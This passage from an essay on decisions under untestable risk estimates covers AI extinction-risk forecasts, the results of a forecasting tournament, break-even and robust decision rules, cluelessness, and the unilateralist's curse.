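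Estimates also differ widely between groups. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave a median between 40% and 60%. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because people who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical and the organizers had added wording about AI development continuing unimpeded.

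Agreement isn't reassuring either if people copy one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question that the AI researchers had been asked. The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that they probably echo what people have already published, in which case their answers are not independent evidence. Human forecasters may also be tempted to copy the tournament's medians, now that these are public.

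### What the first 38 answers showed

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

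| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. How strongly this favors the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, all four together were about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so they may amount to a single surprise, in which case the factor is nearer 2.5.

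The experts' advantage also didn't extend to climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. One possible explanation for both sets of results is that specialists expect rapid progress in their own fields, which happened to be closer to the truth for AI.

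Across all questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual ones.

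These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who insists on using the tournament's extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually outperform specialists. On the questions resolved so far, the superforecasters did no better than the specialists, and on AI questions they did worse. Later contests between superforecasters and AI systems, such as ForecastBench, don't settle whose extinction figures to prefer, because they test short-range questions.

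### What near-term answers can say about 2100

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates deserve trust. But the correlations between the two were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view about extinction. Short-range accuracy may still matter, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look smaller. But nobody can currently defend a high or a low estimate of extinction risk by pointing to its supporters' scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that accuracy feedback in this field is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

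An outcome can favor one view over another only if the two views imply different probabilities for it. In its original report on the tournament, the institute compared the participants who were most and least worried about AI and found that they largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. If the two groups give an event the same probability, the result can't show which group is right about 2100.

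The groups did disagree about the speed of AI progress, but their answers test only one part of an extinction estimate, the chance that very capable AI will arrive. The other part is the chance that it would then cause extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070.

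| Median estimate of extinction by 2100, follow-up survey | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

By their own figures, the superforecasters' estimate would have risen to only about 1% if rapid progress had convinced them that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070. That is a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption. Most of the disagreement would have remained, because it is about what AGI would do, which the resolved questions on benchmarks, weapons and energy can't settle. Questions about smaller failures to control AI would help more, but even a perfect record on them wouldn't show how often a small failure grows into a catastrophe.

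Near-term questions are better at exposing bad reasoning than at confirming good reasoning. If a low estimate of extinction risk assumes that AI will improve slowly, faster progress is a reason to revise it, and if a high estimate assumes that a certain capability will arrive by a certain year, it loses some support when the year passes without it. Even if an estimate's premises have all held up so far, it could still be ten times too high or too low, because the last step, from capable AI to extinction, has never been observed.

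The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. A yes would be strong evidence that superforecasters had misjudged the pace, since it is nine times as probable on the experts' figure. The extinction forecasts will remain almost untested, because both groups put the chance of survival to 2030 above 99.9%. Even survival to 2100 would reveal very little. Someone who began with equal confidence in the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would then have 49.3% confidence in the experts' figure and 50.7% in the superforecasters'.

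## How should one decide when the estimates cannot be tested in time?

Someone choosing a policy this year cannot find out whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. But she may not need to know, because both may lead to the same choice. If they don't, she may still be able to delay, commit in stages, or find an option that is acceptable under both estimates.

### Break-even and sensitivity analysis

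Break-even analysis starts by working out how likely an event would have to be for acting to be worthwhile. The decision maker then checks whether all credible estimates fall on the same side of that threshold. Suppose a precaution would remove a risk entirely. If the loss it prevents is 1,000 times its cost, the threshold is 0.1%. Both 0.38% and 3% are above that, so people who accept either estimate should take the precaution. If the loss is only ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%, and neither group should take it. The eightfold disagreement affects the decision only when the loss is between about 33 and 263 times the cost. If the precaution would remove only a tenth of the risk, those ratios would be ten times higher.

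The philosopher Huw Price wants the public to remember that larger possible losses justify attention to smaller probabilities, and he offers the title of his article, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), as a slogan. He quotes Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

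People can use break-even analysis without agreeing on a probability, but they have to agree on which estimates are credible. If they accept every number anyone has proposed, the estimates will nearly always fall on both sides of the break-even probability. Credible estimates can also fall on both sides, as the 1976 vaccination advisers' odds did. It then helps to know which inputs could change the choice.

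One can answer this with sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs over their plausible ranges. The drastic option from earlier has a gain of 1, a harm of 4 and a threshold of 80%. If the best guess at its chance of success is 85%, its expected value is 0.85 − 0.60 = +0.25. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Plausible range | Expected value at the low end | Expected value at the high end |
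|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% to 95% | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Gain | 0.8 to 1.2 | +0.08 | +0.42 |
| Harm | 3 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Only the chance of success can reverse the decision by itself, so it is the first input to investigate. But changing one input at a time can miss combinations that reverse it together. If the gain is 0.8 and the harm is 5, the expected value of acting is −0.07, although neither change alone would reverse the decision.

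### The value of testing first

The same drastic option illustrates the value of testing first. Suppose its true success rate is either 90% or 70%, with equal probability. Acting is worth +0.5 at 90% and −0.5 at 70%, so acting now is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. Someone who learned the true rate first would act only at 90%, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 on average. Learning the rate first is therefore worthwhile if the test and any delay together reduce the value by less than 0.25.

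A test is worth less to someone who already leans strongly one way.

| Chance that the true rate is 90% | Best choice without a test | Value without a test | Value with a perfect test | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | Either | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | Act | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 100% | Act | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Overconfidence also makes people undervalue testing, because someone who is certain that the rate is 90% sees no reason to test it. Some critics think that writing down probabilities makes this worse. MichaelA (2020), in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, replies that people can write down a wide range instead of a single number, and that they need explicit probabilities to calculate what more information would be worth. He concedes that readers may still focus on the best guess.

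A small pilot can capture much of the value of a perfect test. Suppose the drastic option could be used in 1,000 separate cases, all with the same unknown success rate. Someone could try it on ten cases and continue only if at least nine succeed. The pilot would meet that threshold 74% of the time if the rate is 90%, and 15% of the time if it is 70%.

| Plan for 1,000 cases | Average total |
|---|---|
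| Act in every case, or in none | 0 |
| Try 10, continue if at least 9 succeed | about 145 |
| Try 50, continue if at least 41 succeed | about 222 |
| Try 200, continue if at least 163 succeed | about 200 |
| Know the true rate from the start | 250 |

The pilot cases cause no net loss on average here, because the gains if the true rate is 90% balance the losses if it is 70%. A larger pilot isn't always better, because 200 trials would identify the true rate almost perfectly but leave only 800 cases in which to use that knowledge.

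Waiting for a perfect test would also be better than acting now, which is worth 0, even if the delay reduced the possible gain from 1 to 0.5. But for a person who is 90% sure that the success rate is 90%, acting now is worth 0.40, and waiting would be worth only 0.37 if it cut the gain by a tenth.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a delay of this kind. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The pause lasted well under a year, and the research could still be done afterwards.

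Making an action easier to undo can remove the need for a test. If someone could reverse the drastic option quickly enough to cut the harm from 4 to 1, the threshold for choosing it would fall from 80% to 50%. Acting would then be right whether the probability was 90% or 70%, so learning which was correct would not change the decision.

A small first step can be irreversible. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Nobody could stop the rabbits from multiplying, and they destroyed large areas of farmland, which is why Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of a bad individual decision.

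People who commit in stages also need to decide beforehand what would make them stop. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe assumption-based planning, in which an organization identifies the assumptions that would make its plan fail if they proved false. It can then watch those assumptions instead of waiting for the plan to fail.

Sometimes there is no time even for arithmetic. MichaelA retells the psychologist Gary Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The lieutenant became uneasy and ordered everyone out, and the living room floor collapsed just as they were leaving. The fire was in the basement, which had made the living room too hot and too quiet, but at first he could explain his decision only as extrasensory perception. His unease deserved trust because, like a baseball player's feel for a fly ball,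 it came from long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein add that the environment must give reliable cues for such intuition to be trustworthy. Leaving the building would also have done little harm if he was wrong, so even a modest chance of collapse would have justified it.

### Rules for ranges of probabilities

If credible estimates still fall on both sides of the threshold and no more tests are possible, one answer is to keep the whole range, such as a 75% to 95% chance that the drastic option succeeds, and choose a rule for dealing with it. Much of the work on such rules comes from researchers who study "deep uncertainty", in which people can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood.

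Under maximin expected utility, a rule Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, a person calculates each option's expected utility at every probability in the range and picks the option with the best worst case. Under minimax regret, the person picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Under Martin Starr's domain criterion, the person picks whichever option is best over the largest share of the range. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing, which means setting a standard for what is good enough and choosing the option that meets it under the widest set of circumstances.

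| Rule | Acting | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at a best guess of 85% | +0.25 | 0 | Act |
| Maximin: worst expected utility | −0.25 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret: largest shortfall | 0.25 | 0.75 | Act |
| Domain criterion: share of range where best | 75% | 25% | Act |
| Robust satisficing: share with at least 0 | 75% | 100% | Do nothing |
| Robust satisficing: share with at least 0.1 | 65% | 0% | Act |

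The last two rows differ only in the standard, so a person who uses robust satisficing has to defend hers.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare such a range to a committee in which each member is sure of a different probability. Under maximin, the most pessimistic member always decides. If the range were 79% to 99%, acting would be better across 95% of the range and could be worth as much as +0.95, but maximin would still reject it because its worst case is −0.05. Other rules fail differently. One permits any option that at least one member ranks first, which here allows both acting and doing nothing. Another permits only an option that every member ranks first, which here rules out both.

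Around 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method that uses computers to test decisions against many possible futures. In one study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared three policies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together. They couldn't settle on single values for many inputs, so they tested the policies on 1,611 combinations of plausible values. They also mapped which policy would do best at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of markets not working as simple economic theory predicts. Combining taxes and subsidies was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A government could use that map without knowing either probability exactly. Planners can also use such results to improve their options. In a flood-protection example in BSPS's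 *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, the first round of analysis may suggest new arrangements of walls, which the planners then test.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing over Starr's criterion, which they compare to plurality voting. Suppose 60% of a committee prefers a tax with subsidies and 40% prefers a tax alone. If planners split the combined policy into versions with large and small subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each member votes for every acceptable option, so most supporters of one version would also vote for the other. This avoids the problem only if the standard for an acceptable option stays fixed when options are added. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" by regret, which can change when someone adds an option. Mogensen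 and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes, since a runaway greenhouse effect would be catastrophic even if no available policy could have prevented it.

They also raise the harder problem that saying an option does well over "75% of the range" requires weighting each part of the range. If those weights are probabilities, Leonard Savage's objection applies, because the weights yield a single probability that the person might as well use. Equal weights on everything from 75% to 95%, for example, average to 85%. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the range may describe an imprecise opinion rather than a list of candidates for one correct figure. But they are unsure how persuasive people will find this, because researchers in this field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if a correct one existed.

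Robust satisficing has no track record either. Its supporters developed it for policies whose effects take decades to appear, so Mogensen and Thorstad think the case for it has to rest on intuitions about good choices.

### Forecasts that have passed some tests

A source may also be calibrated in some ways and untested in others. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) applies the maximin idea to this case. The decision maker considers every pattern of true frequencies consistent with the tests the forecaster has passed, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case average. That policy ignores the forecasts and prepares for the worst outcome if the forecaster has passed no tests, and takes the forecasts at face value if the forecaster is fully calibrated.

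Suppose people know only that a forecaster's probabilities are right on average over all her events, as with the overconfident forecaster, whose 100 probabilities added up to 50 when 50 events happened. The cautious policy is then to treat every event as having a 50% chance. Under this policy, someone considering the drastic option would never act, and would avoid losing 25 on the events the forecaster put at 90%. But someone who could gain or lose 1 on each event would miss an average gain of 0.20 per event, because the forecasts did separate likely events from unlikely ones.

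Kiyani and colleagues found that a cautious person can take forecasts at face value if they are right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. This condition, called decision calibration, is weaker than full calibration. For the drastic option there are only two such groups, forecasts above 80% and forecasts below it. Checking two large groups takes far fewer cases than checking every forecast value. Forecasts that pass may still be wrong for some cases within a group, but no other way of using them has a better worst case. People with other thresholds need their own tests, though one forecaster can pass the tests for many decisions at once.

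The researchers also measured how much performance the cautious policy gives up, using models that predicted California house prices and demand for shared bicycles. They compared it with a policy that trusted the forecasts, first on ordinary data and then on outcomes altered to hurt the trusting policy as much as the forecasts' known calibration allowed.

| Decision | Conditions | Trusting the forecasts | Cautious policy |
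|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle capacity | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycle capacity | Worst case | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing investment | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing investment | Worst case | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious policy did 2% to 4% worse in ordinary conditions and 5% to 7% better in the worst case. If these were the only two possibilities, it would do better on average only if the worst case were more than 37% likely for the bicycles or 45% likely for the houses. Few people would think a worst case that likely, so the cautious policy makes most sense for people who care more about avoiding a bad result than about the average.

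Later work has found that caution can be unnecessary or harmful. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (November 2026) proves that an automatic controller that keeps forecasting and replanning needs no extra caution if forecast errors don't bias its estimate of how well its own plan will perform. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) finds that people who combine several experts' forecasts by a worst-case rule can do worse than an ideal reasoner, even when every expert is calibrated.

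### Cluelessness

These rules all require someone to put limits on the probabilities. That seems impossible when most of an action's consequences are too remote to foresee. Helping an old woman across the road might eventually lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might leaving her where she is. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls this simple cluelessness and argues that people can ignore such possibilities, because each has an equally plausible counterpart if they act differently.

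Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, but the reasons point in different directions. Saving children from malaria may change a country's population and economic growth, and there are arguments that each change would be good and arguments that it would be bad. If the direct benefit is worth 1 and the indirect effects could have an expected value anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, the direct benefit hardly matters. A break-even test cannot settle the choice, because the credible range extends far on both sides of zero. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is even worse than she thinks.

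Cluelessness is a reason to doubt any confident claim about an action's total effect, but it doesn't favor inaction. A donor who keeps her money will spend it on something, and the indirect effects of that spending are just as hard to predict.

### Fixed rules

Some people respond to unreliable estimates by ruling out certain acts without weighing their consequences. Yudkowsky argued for this in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. If so, a person's feeling that seizing power would be for the best is poor evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware" and recommends a rule that sounds contradictory: for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe.

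A rule against drastic acts makes sense when people's confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose a drastic act gains 1 if it is justified and loses 4 if it isn't, so it is worth taking only if it is more than 80% likely to be justified. If people who feel 95% sure are right only 30% of the time, acting on that feeling loses 2.5 on average, and someone who always refuses does better. She could in theory do as well by lowering her estimate, but she would have to use the same biased judgment to decide how far to lower it. Yudkowsky expects people to tell themselves that their own plan really is beneficial and doesn't merely seem so.

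Yudkowsky discusses a philosopher's scenario in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five others. A human could answer that she can never be in a position to be that certain. Yudkowsky finds this reply partly evasive, since every legal system has to accept some risk of jailing innocent people in order to convict guilty ones. He doesn't regard prohibitions on harming one person to save others as ultimate moral truths, and he wouldn't apply them to a society of AIs that make "well-calibrated estimates". He imagines creatures that overestimate the harm they do to others, who would need the opposite rule or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. His case therefore depends on the direction of human bias. He appeals to historical statistics about that bias but doesn't supply any.

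*Claude's Constitution* describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they think clear rules make most sense where errors would be very serious or where individual judgment may not be reliable enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

A second argument for restraint applies even when the estimates are unbiased. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some action without the others' consent. Each member independently estimates the action's value and acts if her estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person will wrongly act 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one person acts is 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of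 20. In one of their examples, 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles, 19 decide against it, and one goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that many people judge one option instead of one person judging many. They propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. One way to comply is to require a higher estimate before acting. If true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. They can do this without communicating, but they need to know roughly how many others could act. The group can also vote or let one member decide, even one picked for an irrelevant reason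 such as height.

| Rule for a group of five | Chance of acting if the true value is −1 | Chance of acting if the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | almost 100% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

In this model, a vote prevents nearly all the harmful actions and few of the beneficial ones. It works this well because the five people's errors are independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken report, a vote will not correct the mistake.

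Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if a society is already too hostile to dissent, the curse may accidentally bring it closer to the right balance, in which case following the principle would do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on GreaterWrong, takes the dissidents' side. No one has counted enough cases to say which view is right in general.

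The curse also affects people who can block an action. If any of five countries can veto a treaty, a good treaty fails when just one of them underestimates its value enough to veto it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore apply their principle to vetoes too, so the only person who wants to block an action has the same reason to doubt her judgment as she would if she were the only one who wanted to take it.

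### Doing nothing is also a choice

Price argues, like the forecasters who answered Narayanan and Kapoor, that nobody can leave untested estimates out of a decision, because doing nothing is also an option and its merits depend on the same probabilities. He admits that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and come from experts' qualitative judgments. But when a choice is unavoidable, he writes, "There is no alternative to working with these rough materials."

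Worst-case rules favor doing nothing only if doing nothing can't turn out very badly. In the examples so far, its value was always 0. If the prediction instead concerns a disaster that would cause a loss of 2, acting might reduce that loss to 1 but cause a loss of 4 if no disaster was coming. Compared with doing nothing, acting still gains 1 if the prediction is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, so the threshold for acting is still 80%. If the probability of disaster could be anything from 75% to 95%, the worst expected result of doing nothing is −1.9 and the worst of acting is −1.75. A person using maximin would therefore act, although she would have done nothing in the earlier examples.

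Price is right that nobody can avoid relying on estimates, but this doesn't make the estimates any better or justify drastic action. He sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, for example by investigating it, but a drastic response that could itself do great harm has to meet a higher one. Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a catastrophic risk, but if the proposed remedy could also be catastrophic, its supporters have a burden of proof too.

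Fixed rules also depend on an estimate. Someone who refuses ever to seize power for the common good assumes that people who feel justified in doing so are right less often than the threshold requires. That estimate covers a class of acts, many of which have already happened, so historians could test it by counting how often people who took power believing it was for their country's good were right.
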